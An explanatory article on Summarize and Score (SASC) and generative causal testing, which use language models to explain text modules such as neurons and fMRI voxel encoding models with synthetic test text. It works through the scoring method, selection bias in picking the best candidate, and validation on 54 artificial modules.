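# Natural-language explanations of text modules and brain responses, tested with synthetic text

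## Text modules, voxels and what an explanation of one claims

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, contains many thousands of internal components that nobody designed individually, and finding out what any of them responds to is slow work. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the statistical models they fit to brain scans. Such a model can predict how a small patch of cortex will respond to a story, but it is hard to learn almost anything about why from its parameters. Since 2023, researchers have tried the same method on both problems. They give a language model a list of the texts that produce the strongest response in a component or brain model, ask it for a short phrase that summarizes the list, and then have it write new text to test the phrase.

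*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), which runs that test entirely on a computer. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) built on SASC with generative causal testing (GCT), in which people read the fresh text in a brain scanner. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the GCT paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*.

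Singh and colleagues define a text module as any function that takes in text and returns a single number on a continuous scale. This definition is broad enough to include both the probability a language model assigns to a particular next word and a formula that predicts how part of a person's brain will respond to a sentence.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. Researchers also study learned directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many positions, and "unit" refers to either a neuron or a learned direction. A neuron yields ten numbers for a ten-token sentence, so it becomes a text module only once someone chooses how to reduce them to one. Researchers usually take the average. This does little harm with short phrases, but in a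 long sentence it can hide a unit's strong response to a single word.

SASC needs only black-box access to a module, which means it feeds in text and records the number that comes out, without inspecting the weights. The same procedure therefore works for a neuron and for a model of the brain, which have nothing in common internally. However, investigators learn only how the module responds to the text they test. If that text contains no mathematics, a module that responds to mathematics will seem to respond to something else, or to nothing in particular.

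### Voxels and the BOLD response

The other running example is a model of a voxel. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by recording the changes in blood oxygen that follow it, called the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) response. In *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe this signal as a delayed and smoothed trace of nearby neural activity.

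The SASC and GCT studies used a scanner at the University of Texas at Austin that divides the brain into cubes 2.6 mm on a side. These cubes, called voxels, are the smallest volume the scan can measure. Singh and colleagues count roughly 90,000 of them per person in and around the cortex. The scanner takes one image of them all every two seconds, during which a storyteller says about six words.

A voxel's response to a phrase peaks about six seconds after the phrase, a timing that Antonello, Singh and colleagues also saw in their scans. By then the storyteller has spoken about eighteen more words. Each image therefore mixes responses to many words, and nobody can tell from the raw recording which word caused a rise. Separating the responses requires a lot of data and a regression.

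### Fitting an encoding model

The data come from people who listened to stories in a scanner. LeBel and colleagues published brain recordings from eight people who each heard 27 stories, about six hours in all, from *The Moth*, a podcast where speakers tell true stories from their own lives. Three of the eight also heard many more, including stories from the *New York Times* series *Modern Love*. SASC and GCT both use data from these three people, with about 20 hours of stories and 33,000 images for each person.

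Three people is a small sample, chosen deliberately to allow more data from each person. Researchers fit a separate model to every voxel in each person, which avoids averaging across brains that differ in layout but requires enough data from each brain. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that using ten times as many stories raised prediction performance by 122% with features from a small language model, while using a language model ten times larger raised it by about 4.4%.

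An encoding model is fitted to predict a voxel's response from the text a person hears or reads.

1. Feed the transcript of the stories to a language model and record its internal numbers for each word at one middle layer. Antonello, Singh and colleagues used layer 18 of LLaMA and layer 33 of OPT, two openly available models with about 30 billion parameters each. In LLaMA, that layer gives 6,656 numbers per word.
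2. Resample these word vectors so that there is one vector, x(t), for each two-second image.
3. Line up copies of the vectors from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds before each image, to allow for the slow blood response.
4. Find weights that best turn the copies into the voxel's recorded response.

For a given voxel the prediction is then a plain weighted sum:

predicted response at time t = w₂·x(t−2) + w₄·x(t−4) + w₆·x(t−6) + w₈·x(t−8)

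Here each w is a list of 6,656 weights. Giving each delay its own weights allows the regression to estimate each voxel's time course, whereas a simpler analysis would assume one standard curve for the whole brain.

Four lists of 6,656 make 26,624 weights per voxel, to be estimated from about 33,000 noisy images. With so many weights, ordinary regression would fit much of the noise. The researchers instead use ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a weight grows only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the added penalty. Even so, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that predictions stopped improving once language models exceeded about 30 billion parameters. They suspect that the widest models supply more features than there are images to fit them with.

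The researchers test the weights by predicting responses to stories not used in the fitting and correlating the predictions with the measured responses over time. Participants heard each test story five or ten times, and averaging over the repeats removes some of the noise. The test correlation would be 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a useless one.

Across the whole cortex, Antonello, Singh and colleagues report a mean of 0.132 with LLaMA and 0.128 with OPT. Singh and colleagues had earlier reported 0.17 for the same layer of LLaMA. These means are low partly because, as LeBel and colleagues point out, they include the majority of cortical voxels, which are not selective for meaning. Noise also limits how well any model could do. The repeated stories give an estimate of this limit, since differences between the responses to two hearings of one story can't be predicted from the text.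 Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that their models came close to the limit in the precuneus and higher auditory cortex but fell well short of it in the angular gyrus, a region that many researchers associate with high-level meaning. Their best single voxels reached 0.82.

The GCT team picked 500 voxels per person to explain, with varied selectivity, from those with a test correlation above 0.15 (about the top 40%). The average correlation across these 1,500 voxels is 0.35. Squaring that gives about 0.12, so a typical model in the set accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in its voxel's response to the test stories. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and some is presumably real activity that the model misses and that an explanation of the model will therefore miss too.

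### Prediction without a reading

Such a model tells a neuroscientist less than one would hope. By contrast, an older type of encoding model, for which LeBel and colleagues also supply the code, uses the individual speech sounds of American English as its features. If a voxel in that model has a large weight on "sh", the weight can be interpreted, because the researcher built a hypothesis into the features and used the regression to test it.

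The features taken from LLaMA are unlabeled numbers. A large weight on dimension 4,012 shows that this dimension matters but not what it encodes, and whatever it encodes is probably spread across hundreds of other dimensions too. Replacing named features with unlabeled ones made predictions more accurate, but the model no longer expressed a hypothesis about what a brain region responds to. According to Microsoft Research, a good predictive model shows that a region responds to language without showing whether it responds to food, places, numbers or something else.

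The fitted model is a text module, so it accepts any text and returns a predicted response without a new brain scan. A researcher can run every short phrase in the story collection through it and see which ones produce the highest predicted responses.

### What "food preparation" might mean

Singh and colleagues did this for a voxel in the anterior temporal face patch, an area known for responding to faces. Among the phrases with the highest predicted responses were "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and SASC returned the explanation "food preparation". It is a sensible summary. But a reader can take those two words to claim quite different things:

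- The text that excites the module most is about preparing food.
- The module responds to text about preparing food, all of it, and to nothing else.
- This piece of the brain responds to language about preparing food.

SASC is meant to support only the modest claim about a module's strongest responses. Singh and colleagues state that it leaves the rest of the module's behavior undescribed. The modest claim looks true for the voxel model above, judging from the phrases alone.

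The claim about all of a module's behavior is far stronger. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses it as one of its standards for neurons, requiring a neuron to activate on all and only the strings that refer to the concept. Suppose the fifty phrases that activate a module most all concern cooking, and the next five thousand concern people doing things with their hands, such as sewing or tying a shoelace. "Food preparation" would describe the top of the list but not most of what the module responds to. The explanation could also be too broad, if the module responded to slicing and chopping but not to boiling an egg. Or the module might respond to kitchens and, separately, to arguments about money. A module with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic.

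There is some reason to expect voxels to be polysemantic. Each is a cube of cortex 2.6 mm across that contains a great many neurons, and LeBel and colleagues say it is likely to represent several kinds of information. To test this directly, Antonello, Singh and colleagues had a language model answer 606 yes-or-no questions about the text of the stories, then found the single question whose answers best predicted each voxel's response. On average, the best question achieved about half the test correlation of the full encoding model, and the full model did better for 79% of voxels. That fits with polysemantic voxels, but some of the shortfall may come from yes-or-no answers failing to capture degrees, or from the list lacking the right question. The GCT paper therefore treats an explanation as a partial characterization of a voxel and warns against reading it as the one true label.

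The explanation "food preparation" describes the encoding model, which may be wrong about the voxel. For example, the voxel might really respond to family, but a relative might be in the kitchen whenever somebody cooks in these stories. The regression can't distinguish the two and may well put its weight on cooking. The model would then predict a high response to "sauteed shiitake", and "food preparation" could describe the model perfectly, even though the voxel didn't respond when the person read a recipe. The test correlation might not reveal the mistake, since the held-out stories come from the same sort of storytelling and can contain the same coincidence.

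Antonello, Singh and colleagues concede that text that drives the encoding model is not guaranteed to drive the brain. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, a commentary in *eLife*, says that encoding methods in general are correlational and cannot settle causal questions by themselves. The food explanation has some outside support, because earlier studies with pictures had suggested a food-selective region in the visual cortex, and GCT gave the explanation "food preparation" for voxels in that part of the brain. But those studies used pictures rather than sentences, and the direct way to check the explanation is to scan people again with new text.

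The activation of a unit inside a language model is read directly from the network, so an explanation that fits the activation describes the unit itself. That fit doesn't establish whether the rest of the network uses the unit in the way the explanation suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats this as a separate, causal claim with its own test.

### Earlier attempts

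The idea of summarizing the text that most activates a unit predates chatbots. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, studied a network that processes image captions one word at a time. They listed the three-word sequences that gave the highest activation in individual units and read the lists by eye, which takes patience. The top 20 sequences for one unit all concerned home electronics, such as phones, remotes and camera parts. Another unit tended to respond most to a vehicle followed by a verb of transport.

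Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, automated the reading for networks that translate or classify text. They collected the sentences that most activated each unit and used a parser, a program that recovers grammatical structure, to split them into candidate words and phrases. As a crude test with artificial text, they repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence, fed the result to the network, and kept the three candidates that produced the strongest response. For one unit, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative". Yet the sentences that most activated that unit include one about animal feed being safe for animal health, which contains none of the three words. The unit may have responded to regulation in general, but the method could not produce that explanation because it could only return pieces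 of the sentences it started from.

Free-form descriptions of neurons first appeared in work on vision networks. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) presented MILAN, which describes a neuron in an image network from the 15 images that activate it most. They paid people to say what such sets of image regions had in common, for about 20,000 units, and trained a captioning model on the answers. MILAN scores a candidate description d for a set of regions E as log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d). The subtraction lowers the score of vague phrases that would suit almost any neuron. One neuron was found to respond to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Another responded to dog faces and to cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the most activating regions do not completely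 characterize what a neuron does.

General-purpose language models then removed the need for parsers and paid annotators. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at about the same time as SASC, used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 when it announced the work. The two methods differ mainly in how they grade an explanation. Bills and colleagues grade it by how well it predicts a neuron's activation on each token, while SASC grades it by how strongly the module responds to new text written to match it.

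## How explanations are written and scored with synthetic text

SASC uses one language model, called the helper model, to summarize a module's top phrases and to write the text that tests the summaries. Singh and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 from early 2023 as the helper. Antonello and colleagues used the same steps, prompts and settings for GCT, but with GPT-4 as the helper.

### From a corpus to five candidates

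The search starts with a corpus. For voxels, Singh and colleagues used transcripts of the stories that people had heard in the scanner. For units inside BERT, an older language model from Google, they used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the corpus into n-grams, usually three words long, removed duplicates, and ran each remaining n-gram through the module, which returned one number for it. GCT also uses single words and pairs, and some published SASC examples, such as "sliced cucumber", have only two words.

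SASC sorts the n-grams by that number, takes the top 50 and draws 30 of them at random. The random draw keeps the summary from depending too heavily on the first few entries, several of which can come from a single vivid sentence because neighboring trigrams share words.

SASC then gives the 30 n-grams to the helper model in a short prompt. The prompt contains the list of phrases, the question "What is a common theme among these phrases?" and the beginning of an answer for the helper to complete. SASC collects five answers as the candidate explanations.

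The question is worded as if the phrases must share a theme. Every module has a top 50 phrases, even one with random weights, and a language model will rarely reply that 30 phrases have nothing in common. A plausible candidate explanation is therefore very weak evidence about the module.

### From a candidate to a score

For each candidate, the helper model receives two more requests. One asks for ten phrases similar to the concept in the explanation, and the other asks for ten phrases that are not similar to it. The software strips out bullet points and extra spaces, converts everything to lowercase and feeds all twenty phrases to the module. The score is:

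explanation score = E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)], in units of σ_f

Here f is the module, Text⁺ is the matching text, Text⁻ is the unrelated text, E is the average, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the module's response over the corpus. A score of 1 means the module's average response was one standard deviation higher for matching text than for unrelated text.

The unrelated text provides a baseline. A module might respond strongly to any tidy phrase from a language model, and without subtracting the baseline, every candidate explanation for that module would score well. Dividing by σ_f puts the scores of different modules on the same scale, so a researcher can compare a neuron with a voxel model.

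This example uses the voxel model whose top n-grams included "sliced cucumber" and "sauteed shiitake", and assumes that one of the five candidates is "food preparation". The test phrases and responses below are invented, as is the σ_f value of 0.30.

| Matching phrase | Response | Unrelated phrase | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| chopping onions | 0.61 | driving to work | 0.02 |
| kneading bread dough | 0.48 | a broken window | 0.10 |
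| boiling pasta | 0.35 | quarterly tax returns | −0.12 |
| peeling potatoes | 0.66 | playing the violin | 0.08 |
| whisking eggs | 0.52 | a thunderstorm at sea | −0.05 |
| marinating chicken | 0.44 | reading a map | 0.04 |
| grating cheese | 0.57 | waiting for a bus | 0.06 |
| preheating the oven | 0.21 | a soccer match | −0.03 |
| slicing tomatoes | 0.70 | the moon landing | −0.08 |
| seasoning the soup | 0.46 | painting a fence | 0.18 |

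The matching phrases average 0.50 and the unrelated ones 0.02. The difference is 0.48, and dividing by 0.30 gives a score of 1.6. If another candidate were "fruits and vegetables", the helper would write phrases like "a bowl of ripe cherries", which mention food but not preparing it. If those averaged 0.29 and the phrases unrelated to this candidate averaged −0.01, it would score 1.0. SASC would return "food preparation" if none of the other three candidates scored above 1.6.

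Because the score is measured in standard deviations of a module's response over the corpus, a module that rarely responds can score high after responding to just one phrase. For example, if a module returns 1 for one n-gram in a thousand and 0 for all the others, its standard deviation is only about 0.03. If only one of the ten matching phrases activates it and no unrelated phrase does, the difference in mean response is 0.1 and the score is above 3. Such a score is decent evidence that the explanation has something to do with the module, but poor evidence that it fits well.

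### Why SASC tests its own summaries

The code that Singh and colleagues published includes a toy example that shows why explanations need to be tested. According to Ecosyste.ms' *automated-brain-explanations*, a copy of the project's documentation, the toy module returns the length of a string. The three longest of the eight entries in its corpus are "hippopotamus", "rhinoceros" and "elephant", so someone who looked only at those three could conclude that the module responds to animals.

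New text can expose the mistake. If the helper model writes "cat" and "horse", the module returns 3 and 5. The corpus average is 5, so neither word gets an above-average response. The test works here only because the new text doesn't repeat the coincidence in the corpus. If the helper had written "crocodile" and "chimpanzee", the false explanation would have passed the test.

The variety of the test text therefore matters a lot, but SASC's prompts encourage it only by asking for ten phrases. The more recent *SAEExplainer* (2026) explains the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a language model's activations using a large set of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Its prompt is much more demanding than SASC's. It requests natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that have different subjects and scenarios and cover different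 aspects of the description.

The helper must also write from the explanation alone. If it also saw the top n-grams, it could imitate them and get a strong response even for a poor explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) instead gives a language model 15 real excerpts that activated a feature and asks for ten new texts like them. In preliminary experiments, adding an automated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, presumably because some descriptions steered the writing away from whatever the feature responds to. Leaving the descriptions out made sense there because the aim was to measure the feature rather than to test an explanation of it.

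SASC uses the same helper model to write explanations and test text. If the helper uses a phrase in an unusual sense in an explanation, it will use the same sense in the test text, so the test won't catch this and a person who reads the explanation later will misunderstand it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against this with two language models, Qwen and Mistral. Each writes descriptions, and the other predicts from them whether the feature is active in a given excerpt. Some excerpts are deliberately difficult because a similar feature is active in them but the feature under test is not. SASC's unrelated text is far easier to tell apart from the related text, since for an explanation about cooking, almost any text on another topic counts as unrelated.

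Even so, on modules whose correct explanation was already known, Singh and colleagues recovered more correct explanations when they used this simple test's score to choose among candidates than when they summarized n-grams without it.

### What the corpus allows

The search accounts for almost all calls to the module. Testing five candidates takes 100 calls, whereas the stories contain about 140,000 different trigrams and WikiText contains about 9.2 million. Search time grows in proportion to the number of unique n-grams, so searching WikiText takes about 66 times as long as searching the stories. Voxel models reduce the computation somewhat because they all use the same language-model features. LLaMA has to process each n-gram only once, and applying another voxel's weights to the result takes little compute.

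Singh and colleagues tested how much text SASC needs by running it on random subsets of WikiText's trigrams. They used 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known keyphrase. The explanations stopped getting more accurate at around 100,000 n-grams. The story corpus is slightly larger than that, so it may be large enough. However, many of the modules respond to broad topics such as sports or health, which appear in any large sample of Wikipedia. A module that responds only to chess openings could easily need more text.

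A large corpus doesn't help if it lacks the subject a module responds to. Singh and colleagues recovered fewer correct explanations when they gave modules n-grams from an unrelated dataset. The test text can't correct this, because the helper model writes only about the five candidate explanations, which all come from n-grams in the corpus. If the corpus contains no mathematics, a module that responds most to equations and a little to counting might be explained as "counting", with a respectable score.

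A wider corpus would cover more subjects, but it would take more computing time and include text unlike the stories used to fit the voxel model. The model would return a prediction for a trigram about organic chemistry, although that prediction would not be based on scans of anyone listening to chemistry. Antonello and colleagues found that text unlike the fitting data was harder to predict and worse at driving responses in the scanner. Using only stories limits the explanations to subjects that storytellers talk about, but there is some reason to trust the model's predictions on those subjects.

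Even when an n-gram appeared in the stories used for fitting, the voxel model receives a different input for it during the search. LLaMA processed each word as part of a running story during fitting, but in the search it processes only three words, with no text before them.

### One phrase for the strongest responses

The top 50 trigrams are only one in 2,800 of the 140,000 total, and the helper model writes its explanation without any information about how the module responds to the rest. Singh and colleagues suggest that choosing the n-grams differently could extend the method to a module's whole behavior.

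Later work on features has moved toward including weaker examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the explaining model up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. A description then has to account for moderate and weak responses too, which should make it easier to spot a theme that holds only for the strongest examples.

SASC describes each module with one short phrase, which can be inadequate for polysemantic modules. Suppose a module responds to both cooking and arguments about money. If 40 of its top 50 n-grams concern cooking and ten concern money, a random sample of 30 will contain about 24 on cooking and six on money. The helper model might summarize only the cooking n-grams, or it might return a phrase broad enough to cover both, such as "household activities". If the module responds even slightly less to money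 than to cooking, the money n-grams could all fall outside the top 50. SASC would then return "cooking" with a high score, which would be accurate because text about cooking does excite the module, but the output would give no sign that the module also responds to money.

Antonello and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested two explanations for the same voxel with new scans. Usually only one raised the voxel's response. They attribute this to SASC's reliance on the top n-grams and propose summarizing a broader range of text.

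Two newer methods allow more than one explanation for each neuron or feature. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, one for each concept. It looks for a separate explanation for each group and scores that explanation by how well it predicts the neuron's activation on held-out text. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows several descriptions per feature and measures both how varied the feature's triggers are and how good each description is. Either approach would suit the cooking-and-money module better, as long as the collection already includes texts about money.

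The remaining limit comes from using n-grams. A three-word fragment has no position in a document and almost no context, so a list of trigrams cannot reveal that a unit responds to the first word of every paragraph, or to a parenthesis that closes one opened twenty words earlier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC misses such patterns, along with low-level patterns in the text.

According to the documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, SASC is worse than the token-by-token method of Bills and colleagues at finding patterns that depend on order. The documentation also describes SASC as simpler and faster, and as better at describing meaning from limited data such as fMRI recordings. This seems a reasonable trade-off for voxels, since a brain scan doesn't give an activation for each token.

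### Why the best of five scores too high

SASC reports the score of the winning candidate, which is too high on average. Ten phrases are a small sample, so some candidates will score too high by chance, and choosing the highest score favors them.

A simple calculation illustrates the size of the effect under three assumptions, although the actual variation differs from module to module. First, all five candidates are equally good, as they might be if the helper model returned "food preparation", "cooking" and three more near-synonyms. Second, responses to individual phrases vary around their group's true average with a standard deviation of σ_f. Third, the helper writes new matching and unrelated phrases for every candidate.

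The average of ten phrases then has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The score is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected excess is 1.16 × 0.45, or about 0.52.

If five candidates all have a true score of 1.0, the winner's reported score would therefore be about 1.5. When Singh and colleagues sorted their explanations into topics, they left out units with scores below 1 because they considered those explanations less likely to be correct. Under the assumptions above, a unit whose candidates all have a true score of 0.5 would reach that threshold on average. The excess would also distort a comparison between SASC's winner and a single explanation written by a person, because the person's explanation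 was not chosen as the highest-scoring of five.

Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the standard example, in which someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero. If the value estimates have a standard deviation of one, the option that looks best will appear to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

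Assuming that the candidates are equally good often overstates the problem. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. If only two of SASC's five candidates have a chance of winning, the excess falls to about 0.25. A candidate that is far better than the others wins whether or not it is lucky, so its score has almost no excess. The excess also halves if responses to individual phrases vary half as much.

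Choosing the candidate with the highest score is still sensible, since it is the best available guess. The problem is using the same phrases both to choose the candidate and to report how good it is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this general error as circular analysis, or "double dipping".

Writing more text reduces the excess, to about 0.16 with 100 phrases on each side. Scoring the winner on new text removes the excess entirely and requires fewer phrases. Once SASC has picked a winner, the helper model writes ten new matching phrases and ten new unrelated ones, and the researchers report the score on those alone. The luck that helped the candidate win doesn't affect its score on the new phrases. For five candidates, this raises the number of test phrases from 100 to 120. Tests on real text can use the same safeguard. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*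 uses separate articles for writing and evaluating explanations, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.

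## Tests on modules whose correct explanation is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a neuron or a voxel, so a high explanation score can't be checked against the truth. Singh and colleagues therefore built 54 artificial modules whose correct explanations they knew. They chose a key phrase for each one, such as "math", "sports" or "terrorism", built the module to respond to it, and ran SASC to see whether it would recover the phrase.

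The modules rely on Instructor, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Each module computes:

f(text) = −‖e(text) − e(key phrase)‖

Here e is the embedding, and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The minus sign makes the response rise as the text gets closer in meaning to the key phrase, up to a maximum of zero. As a check, Singh and colleagues wrote five phrases by hand for each key phrase. The modules responded more strongly to the phrases written for their own key phrases than to those written for other modules.

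### How often SASC found the key phrase

The key phrases come from a collection of 54 text datasets, each with a short description such as "is about physics". In the default condition, SASC took its n-grams from the module's own dataset; in the second, it took them from a different dataset picked at random. In the third, Singh and colleagues added random noise to the module's responses during the n-gram search, with a standard deviation three times that of the responses. They ran every condition three times and compared SASC with a version that summarizes the top n-grams but skips the scoring step.

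| Condition | Correct with scoring | Correct without scoring | Share of errors that scoring removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 75% | 53% |
| Unrelated corpus | 67% | 54% | 28% |
| Noisy module | 68% | 46% | 41% |

The standard errors are between two and four percentage points, so the gain from scoring is clear in every condition, but the difference between 67% and 68% is too small to be meaningful.

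Scoring removed the smallest share of errors when the corpus was unrelated, which makes sense because scoring can't help when none of the five candidates is right. Noise instead puts many irrelevant n-grams in the top 50. With noise this large, the correlation between a module's noisy and true responses is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. If responses follow a normal distribution and the top 50 n-grams are the top 1%, their true responses average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.7 without noise. The list still leans toward the right topic, so the five candidates probably vary in quality. Singh and colleagues added no noise when scoring, so this step could pick out a good candidate if there was one.

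The default result of 88% probably overstates how well the method works. The n-grams for the sports module came from text about sports, so a helper model could have answered "sports" after reading 30 of them drawn at random, without any information from the module. Someone explaining a real neuron has no corpus already matched to the correct explanation and has to search general text.

The unrelated corpus removes most of this help but not all of it, because 11 of the 54 datasets concern emergencies, with key phrases such as "evacuation", "shelter", "rescue" and "water". For a module based on one of these datasets, a randomly chosen replacement had roughly a one in five chance of being another emergency dataset. A search of Wikipedia or a large story collection should fall between the two conditions, since it covers many topics without concentrating on the right one.

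### Other methods and settings

Two older methods did far worse in the default condition. A gradient-based method, which uses the module's internals to construct text that excites it, led to the right answer for about 9% of modules. Topic modeling, which groups words that tend to occur together, led to the right answer for about 11%, even though it had up to 25 chances per module. Singh and colleagues took the five topics that best matched a module's top n-grams and accepted a match with any of the top five words in each topic. They attribute the method's failure to using the same 100 topics for all the modules, since few of those topics fitted any particular one. Because both methods did so poorly, the comparison with unscored summaries is more informative.

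SASC was not very sensitive to its settings. Using two-word n-grams instead of three-word ones lowered accuracy from 88% to 82%, and four-word n-grams gave similar results. Replacing GPT-3 with LLaMA-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, gave 87% when LLaMA-2 wrote the summaries and 85% when it wrote the test text. These differences are within about two standard errors. Much smaller helper models did produce worse explanations, however. Across four OpenAI models of different sizes, the larger models generally gave explanations more similar to the correct ones.

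### Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

In all three conditions, explanations with higher scores were more often correct. This is the main evidence that the score measures reliability. It matters more for practical use than the 88%, because a researcher with thousands of unexplained neurons can't check every explanation but can discard those with low scores.

Interpreting a particular score is harder. Singh and colleagues plotted cumulative accuracy, which pools explanations over a range of scores, so the curve doesn't give the chance that an explanation scoring 1.5 is correct. The artificial modules' responses also all change gradually with meaning, and every text gets some intermediate value. None of the 54 behaves like a rarely active neuron, which can score high on a single phrase. The finding that higher scores are better may well apply to real neurons, but a cutoff calibrated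 on these modules might not.

### How strict was the grading?

Counting correct answers requires deciding when two phrases mean the same thing. Singh and colleagues labeled each explanation by searching it for keywords, then corrected any wrong labels by hand. They say such errors were relatively rare. They accepted "defining or explaining something" for "definition", which seems fair, but rejected "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", which is fairly strict.

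Some keyword lists are loose, though. The list for "rescue" includes "help", the one for "hunger" includes "needs", and the one for "shelter" includes "home". An explanation containing one of these words would count as correct unless the person checking it objected.

As an automatic check, Singh and colleagues used another embedding model, bge-large, to compare each explanation with the correct answers for all 54 datasets. The explanation was closest to its own answer in 44 of 54 cases (81.5%), compared with about 2% for guessing, and its own answer was among the closest two 88.9% of the time. Some of the answers are nearly identical, so a good explanation can fail by being closer to a similar answer than to its own. A vague explanation can also pass, since it only has to be closer to its own answer than to the other 53.

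Singh and colleagues also used BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts from the embeddings of their words. The plateau at around 100,000 n-grams is in BERTScore, not in hand-graded accuracy. Average BERTScore and average accuracy rank the methods in almost the same order, though the paper says the order is exactly the same. Without scoring, accuracy was lower with noise than with an unrelated corpus (46% against 54%), but BERTScore was slightly higher (0.565 against 0.554). The discrepancy is minor, because the difference in BERTScore is well within the error bars.

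A bigger problem is that BERTScore changes little even when quality changes a lot. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used the same 54 datasets to test systems that describe how two sets of texts differ. Their best system gave a description close to the human one for 76% of datasets and had a BERTScore of 0.930, while their worst did so for only 7% but still scored 0.899. They therefore also graded the descriptions by hand, without knowing which system had written each one, on four levels: same meaning, close, correlated but different, and unrelated. Only 31 of the best system's 54 results reached the top level. SASC's results might look less clear-cut on such a scale, because "correct" can cover both an exact match and a near miss.

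### Topic without stance

In Zhong and colleagues' task, each dataset had a positive and a negative class, and a system had to describe what distinguished them. In some datasets the classes differed in stance, with one containing texts in favor of environmentalism and the other containing texts against it.

Most of that contrast disappeared when Singh and colleagues turned the datasets into modules. The datasets for and against environmentalism both got the key phrase "environmentalism", and the datasets for and against Hillary Clinton both got "Hillary". A module depends only on its key phrase, so the two environmentalism modules are the same function, and only the n-grams that SASC searched in the default condition differ. The key phrases "health" and "computers" also appear twice, so only 50 of the 54 modules are distinct.

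The grading also ignores stance. Both environmentalism modules have the same keyword list, so "environmental issues" counts as correct for either. The dataset of text offensive to women and the dataset of text supporting feminism have different key phrases ("sexist" and "feminism") but the same keyword list, which includes "women".

More careful key phrases might not have fixed this, because Instructor is poor at distinguishing support for a claim from opposition to it. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used the version of Instructor from the SASC experiment to retrieve arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. On one dataset, 41.1% of the retrieved arguments concerned the right claim but took the wrong side, while only 2.7% took the right side of a different claim. BGE-Large, from the same family as the model used for the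 automatic check, made similar errors.

Many other embedding models also handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence about a polar bear study and obesity with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Most of the models did not place the paraphrase much closer to the original than the negation. A module built around "opposition to environmentalism" would therefore probably respond strongly to an environmentalist's speech. The SASC experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the method can detect a unit or voxel that responds to disapproval or to one side of an argument.

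### "Ungrammatical" recovered as "language"

For the module with the key phrase "ungrammatical", SASC returned "language", which Singh and colleagues counted as an error. They suggest that such failures may occur because n-grams do not capture the pattern or because the module does not represent its key phrase properly.

Both probably apply here. Three words cut from the middle of a sentence are rarely grammatical alone, so trigrams are a poor way to show that a module responds to mistakes. The module also measures closeness in meaning to the word "ungrammatical", so it should respond more to text about grammar, such as "a syntax error", than to an ungrammatical sentence, such as "he go home yesterday". If so, "language" is a vague but reasonable description of what the module does, and the supposedly correct answer is partly wrong.

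The same doubt applies to other key phrases that name a property of text instead of a subject. A module built on "sarcasm" may respond to discussions of sarcasm but not to sarcastic remarks. The problem hardly arises for subjects like sports or physics, since the module should detect text about them.

### Modules with more than one topic

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers often test explanation methods on units with known concepts. Such a test is limited because someone has to choose the concept, so a short phrase for it usually exists. All 54 of SASC's modules have such a phrase. Real units may not have one, because many neurons are polysemantic, according to *NeuronScope*, and voxels may be too. SASC's 88% accuracy on single-topic modules is therefore not an estimate of how often it will be right about real units.

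Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) introduced a larger set of tests, including harder cases, in *FIND*. They call the 54 SASC topics a "tiny" benchmark and offer more than 2,000 functions, most of them operations on numbers or strings. The functions most like SASC's modules return the probability that Vicuna, an open chatbot model, assigns to "yes" when asked whether a word is associated with a concept. Of these, 140 have one concept and 60 have two, such as "winter sports or plants and botany".

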